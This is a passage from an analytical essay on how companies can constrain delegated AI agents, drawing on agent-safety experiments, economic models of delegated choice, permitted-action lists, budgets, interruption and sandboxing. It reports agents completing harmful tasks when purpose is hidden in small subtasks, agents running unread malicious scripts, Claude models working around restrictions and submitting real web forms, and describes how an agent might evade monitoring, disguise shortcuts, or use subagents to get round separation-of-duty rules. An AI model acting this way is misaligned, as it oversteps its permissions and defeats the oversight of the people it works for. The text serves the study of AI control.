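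The evidence is a harder problem because 50 actions allow about 2 × 10^32 different sequences of 19 steps, so any evidence about all of them comes from a tiny sample. That sample will consist mostly of what earlier agents chose to do, and a better planner may choose something that none of them tried. Osogami argues only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length, not that length directly measures risk. The rule would slow the spread of autonomous agents, as Osogami intends.

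Consulting a reviewer also lowers the risk only if the reviewer notices a problem. If the reviewer approves every continuation, ten stretches of 20 steps carry the same 18% risk as one stretch of 200.

A limit on each agent would encourage developers to divide the work among several agents, much as Armstrong's robot got around its penalty by building a second robot. Osogami proposes counting the agents' actions together. When one agent passes its results to another, their actions form a branching graph, and the limit applies to the size of the whole graph. A central controller can keep this count. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate unknowingly.

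### When small steps hide the purpose

Reading a step is a useful check only if the reader can tell what the step is for. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, provide evidence on this from AI agents that operate a desktop computer. They wrote 300 tasks with innocent instructions, where the harm comes either from the surroundings, such as a fraudulent website, or from doing what the user asked, such as sending a confidential document to an outsider. They ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused the harm.

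In one of their experiments, an *orchestrator*, OpenAI's GPT-5, divided each of 80 tasks into subtasks and wrote an instruction for each subtask. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet then carried out the instructions with mouse and keyboard. It could take up to 20 steps per task, and the researchers varied how many it could use on a single subtask.

| Steps allowed per subtask | Orchestrator's turns | Tasks the orchestrator refused | Tasks the executor refused |
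| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

The orchestrator refused three times as many tasks when it had to hand over the whole task at once. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the instructions it had to write. An instruction for 20 steps has to set out the full course of action, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, which makes the danger visible, whereas an instruction for two steps may be only to type a user name. With the largest subtasks, the orchestrator also sometimes rewrote a harmful task into a protective one or told the executor to stop before the irreversible step, but it never did either with the smallest subtasks.

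The only large increase in refusals comes when one instruction covers the whole task. The difference between 5 and 7 could easily be chance, so seeing the whole task seems to matter more than seeing a larger part of it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how much harm results, because it counted refusals and all 80 tasks had ended in harm in at least one earlier run. The models refused only a minority of the tasks at every setting, at most 6 with the smallest subtasks and at most 17 with the largest. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, which may recognise more of these dangers whatever the size of the subtasks.

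The results also weaken the argument that small steps give the company more chances to stop. With two steps per subtask, the orchestrator had ten turns in which it could have refused. In Ding and colleagues' main experiments, almost all of its refusals came before it handed over any subtask. Claude 4.5 Sonnet working alone also rarely refused after the first step.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in 73.0% of the 300 tasks when working alone and in 92.7% as the executor under GPT-5. The second setup split the work into pieces and also put a different model in charge. But when Claude 4.5 Sonnet filled both roles, the figure was still about 91%, so most of the increase does not depend on GPT-5. Part of it could come from the larger number of steps that the two-model system was allowed. But refusals also fell sharply. Claude alone refused about a quarter of the tasks in all three runs, while the pair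 of Claudes refused fewer than 1%.

Ding and colleagues also tested Claude on 43 tasks that it had refused when working alone but accepted as an executor. It did harm in 27.9% of them when given the user's original instruction again, and in 79.1% when given the orchestrator's subtasks as one long list. When it was asked to work out what the user had wanted from the list and a screenshot, and then acted on its own reconstruction, it did harm in 86.1%. The researchers chose these tasks because the two arrangements had differed on them, which exaggerates the gap. Still, a model that receives all the small steps at once may not recover the purpose that their writer left out.

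"Coarse" means something different in this experiment than it does for menus. The single instruction for a whole task could be quite detailed, and the examples that Ding and colleagues print are numbered lists of clicks. Such an instruction determines most of how the task is carried out and also lets the reader see the entire task. A company can do the same by listing a complete 200-step plan as one item. The reader then sees every step and where the steps lead, and the predictor rates the plan as a whole. But the plan cannot respond to anything its author failed to foresee, like the error log that the agent used to choose which patch to apply.

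*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), a survey of how people build agents, describes a compromise in which developers specify the stages of the work and the points at which a person must approve it, and the model makes the smaller decisions within each stage. A reviewer can then follow the purpose of the work, though each stage is still a coarse option.

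Checking every step can also work better when the check takes the step's purpose into account. Ding and colleagues tested MirrorGuard, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and the current screen before each action. On 50 especially difficult tasks, it reduced the share ending in harm from 100% to 24% for one agent and from 96% to 70% for another. With the first agent, it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, a rate few companies would accept.

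### Is any step basic?

The case for small steps assumes that there is a bottom level, at which an option leaves nothing open. Philosophers have looked for such a level in human action, and they call an action *basic* if a person does it without doing something else as a means to it. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, gives an argument that some actions must be basic. You can make a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding a cocktail onion, but knowing this is no use unless you know how to mix a Martini. You may know how to do that by doing something else, and so on. If the series never reached something you can simply do, you could not put any of this knowledge into practice.

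Philosophers disagree about where the series ends. Arthur Danto and Donald Davidson held that basic actions are movements of the body, such as raising an arm. Others, including Small, also count skilled actions as basic, such as tying a shoelace or playing a scale. On this view, the bottom level differs between people and changes with practice. A beginner plays C sharp by moving a finger in a certain way, while a pianist just plays it.

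Michael Thompson and Douglas Lavin doubt that actions have a bottom level. To push a stone along a path, someone must first push it part of the way, and before that a smaller part, so every action seems to contain an earlier one that serves as a means to it. Small thinks this objection defeats the usual account of basic actions but not the argument that basic actions must exist. Small proposes that basic actions do have means and ends inside them, organised differently from those of a deliberate plan.

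A computer agent's programmers decide what its lowest-level actions are. The agents that Ding and colleagues tested had about a dozen of these primitive actions, including clicking on a point, pressing a key and typing text. Being primitive doesn't make an action safe, since a click can close a window or transfer money, depending on what is under the pointer.

Davidson argued that if you flip a switch, turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar, you have done one thing that can be described in three ways. "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," he wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. McGinn objects in *Action and Trying* that all we ever do is try. A patient with a paralysed arm can try to move it and fail, so even moving our bodies is partly up to nature.

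On either view, every action depends on something else to complete it. Flipping a switch depends on a wire and a bulb, running a script depends on the script, and sending a message depends on whoever reads it. Scripts matter especially because, as Arunkumar and colleagues report, agents increasingly act by writing and running code instead of making a fixed set of calls to other programs. An agent limited to 20 actions could write a thousand commands into a file and run it as a single action. Osogami would not allow this, holding that an agent is unfit for use if its developers cannot establish that each of its actions is safe. Applied strictly, that condition would exclude most agents that can run arbitrary code.

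The company also can't count on the agent to read a script first. In one group of Ding and colleagues' tasks, a software project came with a harmful setup script. Neither Claude 4.5 Sonnet nor the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus ever read it before running it. They relied on the project's description of the script's purpose.

A more useful test than whether a step is basic is whether an optimiser decides what its description leaves open. The wording of the step usually doesn't settle this:

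| Step | No optimiser decides the rest | An optimiser decides the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Run this script" | It compresses last month's log files | It starts an agent and tells it to get the software accepted |
| "Send this message" | It goes to an archive that stores it | It asks a contractor to finish by Friday, whatever it takes |
| "Press Enter" | It adds a blank line to a document | It submits the order that hires the contractor |

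By this criterion, a plan to run 400 fixed tests is a safer kind of option than a single keystroke that starts an agent, no matter how uncertain the test results are.

The answer is often a matter of degree. Almost any message to a person leaves something to the judgement of someone with their own aims, but a request for a copy of an invoice gives the recipient little to decide. A navigation program optimises the route to the airport, but it can only choose among roads. The test therefore identifies the steps that need a closer look, which should cover how hard the optimiser searches and what it can reach.

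The optimisation may also have happened before the agent acts. "Open the link in this email" leaves open what the agent will be asked for on the page, but no search takes place when it clicks. But if the email is fraudulent, someone has already designed the page so that the obvious next steps serve the sender. The agents in Ding and colleagues' study often took those steps.

Finally, a step can pass the test while the series it belongs to fails. "Open the configuration file" leaves almost nothing open about what will happen to the file. But what happens to the project also depends on the other 19 steps, which are still open and which the chooser will select by their forecasts.

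## What limits make a delegated option a real restriction?

When an agent will be searching, the company has to limit the agent itself, and the wording of the task is a weak limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude models worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when they should not have. In one case, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

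A *permitted set* is a firmer limit. Before the work begins, the company decides which executions or proposals the executor may carry out. Economists have studied how to choose such sets since the late 1970s, mainly with managers and regulators in mind, and computer scientists have recently designed versions for AI agents.

### Forbidding some good projects

Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, describe a *principal*, the person or firm that delegates, and an agent with its own preferences. (Mark Armstrong is an economist, not the Stuart Armstrong who devised the corridor robot.) The principal can check the project the agent picks but does not know which other projects were available. In the basic version of the model, the principal also cannot pay the agent for choosing well. It can only announce a set of permitted projects, from which the agent picks the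 one it likes best.

The model grew out of a question about mergers, as Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain in the working version. Suppose a regulator cares about the total gain to firms and consumers, and a firm could merge with either of two rivals, X and Y. Merging with X would gain the firms 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total of 6. Merging with Y would gain the firms 5 and consumers 4, for a total of 9. The firm picks X if the regulator permits every merger with a positive total, but picks Y, which has the higher total, if the regulator permits only mergers that don't hurt consumers. However, the stricter rule would also block a firm that could merge only with X, and the total gain of 6 would be lost.

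In general, a project is worth `u` to the agent and `v + αu` to the principal, where `α` is the weight that the principal places on the agent's interests. Armstrong and Vickers prove that the best permitted set always has a threshold form:

`permit a project if and only if v ≥ r(u)`

If the agent ever has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that would benefit the principal, and be strictest about the ones the agent likes most. Permitting every project that benefits the principal would mean setting `r(u)` at `−αu`. The best threshold in this case is higher than that for every `u` above 0, and the gap widens as `u` grows.

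The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worth having. If the agent would have picked that project, it may now choose another permitted one, which is probably worth more to the principal. The gain is larger when the agent likes the forbidden project a lot, because the agent would have chosen it over more of the alternatives.

A worked case shows how much this matters. Suppose `α` is 0, so the company cares only about `v`, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The agent's benefit `u` is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and has nothing to do with `v`. If the number of available projects follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent random events) with an average of `m`, Armstrong and Vickers's condition for the best threshold has a simple solution:

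`r(u) = m·u / (4 + m·u)`

With an average of 4 projects, the company should permit a project that is worth nothing to the agent whenever `v` is at least 0, but should permit the agent's ideal project only if `v` is at least 0.5. With an average of 20 projects, the second figure rises to 0.83. The company can then expect the following values of `v`:

| What the company does | Average of 4 projects | Average of 20 projects |
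| --- | --- | --- |
| Permits every project | 0 | 0 |
| Permits every project that benefits it | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Uses the best threshold | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Sees every project and chooses for itself | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The obvious rule hardly improves when the agent has more projects, because the agent nearly always finds one that passes, and that project is average for the company. The best threshold improves a great deal, but by permitting about 18% of all projects instead of 35%. Armstrong and Vickers prove, under fairly mild conditions, that the permitted share shrinks whenever the agent gains another source of projects. By this reasoning, an agent that can think up a million plans needs a much stricter permitted set than a contractor who can think up four. The company would also have to distinguish superb plans from excellent ones.

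Other considerations favour a looser set. The permitted share grows with `α`. This resembles the economist Bengt Holmström's earlier *ally principle*, which holds that an agent should get more discretion when its preferences are closer to the principal's. And if finding projects takes effort, the principal may want to permit some that leave it worse off, to give the agent a reason to look. This last point applies more clearly to a contractor than to an AI agent that searches whenever it is told to.

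### What delegated search costs

The best threshold in that example depends on how both parties' benefits vary. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) look for a simpler rule and ask how much the company loses by using it instead of doing the same amount of searching itself. In their main model, the agent thinks up `n` plans, each with a nonnegative value to the company and a nonnegative value to the agent, and proposes one. The company accepts the plan if its value to the company is at least a threshold `θ`. Otherwise, both get 0.

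With a suitable threshold, the company can provably always expect at least half of what it would expect from seeing all `n` plans and taking the best. This holds however much the agent's goals differ from the company's, and the company doesn't need to know anything about those goals. One threshold that works is the median value of the best plan, which the best of the `n` plans is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

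Take three plans whose values to the company are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of the three is worth 0.75 on average. All three fall below `θ` with probability `θ³`, so the median solves

`θ³ = 1/2, which gives θ ≈ 0.79`

Half the time, at least one plan is worth more than 0.79. The agent then proposes such a plan, because it gets nothing if its proposal is rejected. Delegation is therefore worth at least 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.40, which is a little more than half of 0.75.

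The median is a safe threshold for any distribution of values, but it is stricter than necessary here because the company gets nothing half the time. With a threshold of 0.55, the company would get about 0.61 on average, even if the agent always proposed the acceptable plan the company likes least.

In other cases the company can't do much better than half of what it would get by seeing every plan and choosing for itself. Suppose the agent always finds a modest plan worth 1 and, once in a hundred projects, also finds a breakthrough worth 100, but always prefers the modest plan. A company that saw both would average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. If the company accepts modest plans, it gets 1 every time. If it accepts only breakthroughs, it gets 100 once in a hundred projects and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1.

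### Why the guarantee is one half

The proof uses the theory of *prophet inequalities*, which compare a gambler with a prophet. The gambler sees prizes one at a time, can take only one, and can't return to a prize after passing it up. The prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

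If the agent's plans are ranked from most to least preferred, the agent proposes the first one that meets the company's threshold, just as the gambler takes the first prize that is large enough. Samuel-Cahn's guarantee holds for any order of the prizes, and the agent's preferences only determine the order, so the guarantee holds whatever the agent prefers.

The guarantee itself takes a few lines to derive. Let `M` be the value of the best plan, and let `S` be the sum, over all the plans, of the average amount by which each exceeds `θ` (counting 0 when it falls short). The best plan cannot exceed `θ` by more than all the plans do together, so

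`E[M] ≤ θ + S`

The company gets at least `θ` whenever some plan passes, which happens half the time and contributes `θ/2`. It also gets whatever the proposed plan is worth above `θ`. For any particular plan, there is at least a 50% chance that all the others fail, in which case the agent has to propose that plan if it passes. The company therefore collects at least half of `S`, and its total is at least

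`θ/2 + S/2 ≥ E[M]/2`

For the three plans above, `S` is about 0.06, so the total is at least 0.43.

More information improves the guarantee. If the two parties' values are independent and ties never occur, a slightly lower threshold secures `1 − 1/e`, or about 63%, of the ideal. If the company can also see how much the agent would gain from its proposal, and the agent considers many plans, this approaches 74.5%. The company must then demand more of proposals that the agent values highly, as Armstrong and Vickers also found. But asking the agent for a ranked list or a long report achieves nothing further in this model, because an agent that knows how the company will respond to each report sends the one that leads to its favourite outcome.

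To set a good threshold, the company needs to know how hard the agent searches. In the earlier bell-curve model, an agent whose goal was unrelated to the company's compared a million plans and delivered one no better than a random plan. If the company accepts only plans worth at least 4.5, the same agent delivers about 4.6 on average, close to the 4.9 that a perfectly loyal agent would find. But if the company thinks the agent compares only three plans, and sets the threshold at 0.82, the median value of the best of three, it gets about 1.4. A good threshold can make up for a bad goal if the company measures value correctly and the agent asks before acting.

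### Checking first, and checking the right thing

Both conditions matter in the software project, where careful work (worth 6), fast work (worth 9) and the harmful shortcut (worth −20) had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the agent has to propose its way of working before it starts. The company rejects anything worth less than 5 and carries out the fixed plan, worth 4, instead. Delegation is then worth

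`0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.5`

compared with 1.7 without the check. If the agent acts directly and reports afterwards, the company can still disapprove of the shortcut, but the security check has already been off and the figure is 1.7 again. Rejecting a proposal leaves things as they were, whereas rejecting a result usually doesn't.

Now suppose the agent does propose first, but the company sees only speed and the customer's acceptance, and so rates the shortcut at 12. A threshold of 5 lets all three ways of working through, and delegation is back at 1.7. Raising the threshold to 10 makes matters worse, because the shortcut is now the only proposal that passes:

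`0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−20) = −0.8`

An agent that learned the threshold would have a reason to propose the shortcut more often than that.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also assume that searching has no effects apart from its cost. This is reasonable for a firm that studies possible mergers on paper. But an AI agent often tests a plan by trying part of it, so it may cause harm before it has anything to propose.

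A proposal can also itself be a coarse option. If the agent proposes to hire developer B, the company can't verify what B will do. Armstrong and Vickers allow for uncertain outcomes if both parties know the project's expected value when the choice is made, so the company could use the predictor's forecast as its measure. Errors in the forecast could then put a proposal on the wrong side of the threshold, and an agent that knew the predictor's errors could search for plans that exploit them.

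Later research confirms that verification matters a great deal. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, summarise work by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart in which the principal can't see a proposal's value and must allow or forbid each possible action beforehand. No such rule guarantees a fixed share of what the principal could get by choosing with full information. Finding the best rule is computationally hard, but a simple method gets the principal at least a third of what the best rule would.

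Hajiaghayi, Shin and colleagues have also studied a principal who can pay to inspect proposed plans. The agent may misstate a plan's value if inspection is unlikely. Again, no method guarantees a fixed share of what the principal could get with full information. But when delegating is either very cheap or very expensive, some methods come within a fixed factor of the best possible result under these conditions.

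Several agents can be better than one. If each agent proposes a plan and only the winner gains anything, an agent that holds back a plan the principal would like risks losing to a rival. Bechtel and Dughmi showed that the principal's share approaches 100% of the ideal as the number of agents grows, if the agents have similar sets of plans to draw on. This result depends on the agents competing, which eight copies of one AI model may not do if they share a goal and care little about which copy wins.

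Other results show that the principal can still secure a fixed share of the ideal when proposals combine several actions, if removing an action from an acceptable combination always leaves it acceptable. A rule such as "copy the customer database to the test server or give the contractor access to that server, but never both" meets this condition.

All these guarantees depend on some knowledge of how good the agent's plans tend to be. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that no rule can come close to the ideal with a single agent and no such knowledge. A company that repeatedly delegates the same kind of work can learn from experience how good the plans tend to be, but it has to guess for a new kind of project.

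### A fixed list of actions

When an agent has to act as it goes along, a company can apply the permitted set to each action instead of the finished plan. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose a strict version of this. The agent never operates a tool directly. It submits a request that names one of a finite list of action types and fills in the details, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a text. A separate program then makes the decision:

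`σ(action, details, context) → allow or deny`

If the checking program returns "allow", another trusted program performs the action. The checking program contains no language model and always returns the same result for the same input, so persuasion can't change its result.

Bhattarai and Vu are mainly concerned with attackers who hide instructions in documents. Suppose an agent reads a PDF with invisible instructions to email a secret key to a stranger. The agent may believe the instructions and submit the request. But the key is labeled "confidential", and the policy forbids emailing confidential material without a separate step that releases it, so the program blocks the request. If the program is correct and every action goes through it, nothing the agent writes can cause an action that is off the list or that the policy denies.

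The guarantee covers only what the policy forbids. An agent with permission to send emails can send a harmful one, as Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge. If the policy for the payment software allows edits to the configuration file, the agent can switch off the security check unless the policy protects that line. The list of types is finite, but an email can still contain any text. Bhattarai and Vu suggest targets for testing the design, such as wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of ordinary actions, but report no results.

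One reply to the complaint that lists of allowed actions are too restrictive is that a company can add any legitimate action it needs. The only thing it cannot add is unlimited free-form execution.

### Delegation envelopes

A fixed policy may be too rigid for work in which the right action depends on who asked for it and why. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, therefore test each action in four respects: whether it fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, follows an approved method and has the necessary authority behind it. The *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that pass all four tests:

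`D = { a : task(a) and evidence(a) and method(a) and authority(a) }`

The agent acts alone within its limits, asks when a matter is at the edge of them, and hands the matter to somebody else or does nothing when it falls outside them.

In Armesto and Kolb's main example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits it may reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller, but it may not buy the ticket.

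Such tests often involve judgement, so Armesto and Kolb also define an envelope in terms of probability. The agent may act if the probability that all four conditions hold is high enough, and more severe actions require a higher probability. If each condition independently has a 97% chance of holding, all four hold with a probability of about 89%. That might be enough for drafting a message but not for paying an invoice. Unlike Bhattarai and Vu's program, this kind of check can make mistakes, which a clever agent could look for. Armesto and Kolb suggest testing whether rephrasing the instructions changes an envelope, which would be a sign that it is unreliable.

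The framework also requires a separate test for sequences of actions. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid them from doing both for the same payment. Checking each action separately would miss this, just as it would miss small steps that are harmful only in combination. The framework is a proposal that has not yet been tested in experiments, and somebody still has to write the rules for each kind of work.

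### Bounded services and budgets

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes organising advanced AI as a collection of services that perform particular tasks. One example is translation, which Drexler thinks could be both superhuman and safe. Drexler argues that people can limit what a system does by restricting the information and resources that cross its boundary, even if nobody understands how it works inside. A service can also have broad knowledge of the world and still perform only a narrow task.

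For the payment software, the company might use one service to write code and another to test it. Each receives and returns files, and neither has a password for the live system. The coding service can search extensively, but only among files. These restrictions limit harm better than a description of the task does, though a returned file can still contain something dangerous. Drexler expects the approach to ease but not solve the problem of controlling very capable agents.

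A budget limits how much an agent searches or spends, but not what it searches for or spends on. It can therefore make the agent less effective without making its successes any safer. For the agent that tried plans at random, about two plans in 10,000 succeeded, and half of those switched off the security check. If a budget stops that agent after 1,000 plans instead of a million, it succeeds only 18% of the time, and half of those successes, or 9% of all runs, still switch off the check.

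Budgets work better against harms that grow with the amount spent. A prepaid card with $5,000 on it caps what an agent can waste on servers, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending a harmful email for free.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg consider budgets too, in a version of their model where everyone knows the possible plans but somebody has to pay to find out which ones are feasible. The company gives each plan a priority:

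`priority = value − cost of investigating / probability that it is feasible`

A plan worth 10 that costs 1 to investigate and has an even chance of being feasible has a priority of 10 − 1/0.5 = 8. If the company permits only plans with a high enough priority, it again secures half of what it could achieve alone, after subtracting the cost of the search. If the agent can investigate only a limited number of plans, the guaranteed share falls to about 32% of what the company could achieve under the same limit.

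### Stopping midway

The company can also watch the work and call the agent back. In the 1999 work that introduced extended actions to reinforcement learning, Sutton and colleagues proved that this helps under ideal conditions. At each step, the planner compares the value of letting the extended action `o` continue from the current state `s` with the value of returning to the menu and choosing again:

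`stop if Q(s, o) < V(s)`

A planner that follows this rule never does worse, from any starting state, than one that lets every extended action run to its natural end. It does strictly better wherever an interruption has some chance of occurring. This is because it interrupts an action only where switching is better than continuing.

Suppose the company can see halfway through the software project which way the agent is working, before any harm occurs, and the fixed plan would be worth 3 if it started then. The company interrupts only the shortcut, and delegation is worth

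`0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.3`

If the company catches only half of the shortcuts in time, the last term becomes `0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × (−20)` and the total falls to 4.0, which is no better than choosing the fixed plan at the start. Interruption is therefore valuable here only if the company catches more than half of the shortcuts in time.

The theorem assumes that the planner knows the current state and both values. If the shortcut scores 12 on the target measure, continuing looks far better than stopping, and the company never interrupts. The theorem also assumes that the agent's behaviour is fixed. An agent that expects monitoring might take the shortcut early or make it look like routine maintenance. Stopping halfway can also do harm, for instance by leaving a database half converted, but a properly estimated `V(s)` already includes that harm.

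### When the agent may run code or delegate further

Two common permissions put all these limits under strain, because each lets the agent start something that acts on its own.

| Limit | If the agent may run any code | If the agent may delegate further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold for proposals | Works if the company can tell what the code will do | Works if the company can judge the next agent's plan as well |
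| Fixed list of actions | Nearly empty, unless the code's own requests go through the same check | Works if the next agent's requests go through the same check |
| Delegation envelope | Depends on a forecast of what the code will do | Works if the next agent inherits the envelope |
| Bounded service | Works if the code stays behind the same boundary | Depends on which other services it can call |
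| Budget | Works if the count includes everything the code uses | Works if the next agent spends from the same budget |
| Interruption | Works if stopping the agent also stops its programs | Works if stopping the agent also stops the next one |

A guarantee that an agent takes only actions from a fixed list can hold yet provide no protection if one of those actions is running a script, because the script counts as one permitted action whatever commands it contains. The usual remedy is to run the script in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer from which the script can reach anything outside only by submitting requests, and to check those requests.

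Delegation can undermine rules about who does what. Armesto and Kolb's company forbids one person to draft and approve the same payment. An agent that can create a second agent could draft the payment and have the other approve it, and each would obey the rule. Armesto and Kolb say a test for sequences should cover the inheritance of approvals, but the company also has to know that one agent created the other. Limits on the chooser failed to reach its subagents for much the same reason. Drexler's collection of services includes one that develops new services, so a system that can call on that service may gain abilities that the original boundary was meant to exclude.

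Limits tend to hold under both permissions when they apply to a resource instead of to a particular agent. If the pension fund's password isn't on any machine the agent can reach, its scripts and subagents can't use it either. A login that expires on Friday expires for all of them. But an instruction to stay away from the pension fund restricts only agents that have read it and follow it.

Even these limits fail if the agent can get help from someone who has their own resources. A contractor who already has access to the security settings doesn't need the agent's password, and the agent can ask for a favour in a single permitted email. For a project with serious side effects, the company may therefore have to restrict messages as tightly as passwords.

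The company could, for example, give the agent a copy of the payment system in a sandbox with no outside connection, and take only a finished patch out of it. Inside the sandbox, the agent may run any code and create any number of subagents. The company then tests and reads the patch before deciding whether to apply it to the live system. The agent can't learn from the live system or ask the customer questions under this arrangement. The arrangement also depends on the reviewers, since an agent that has compared a million patches may have found one whose harm they cannot see.
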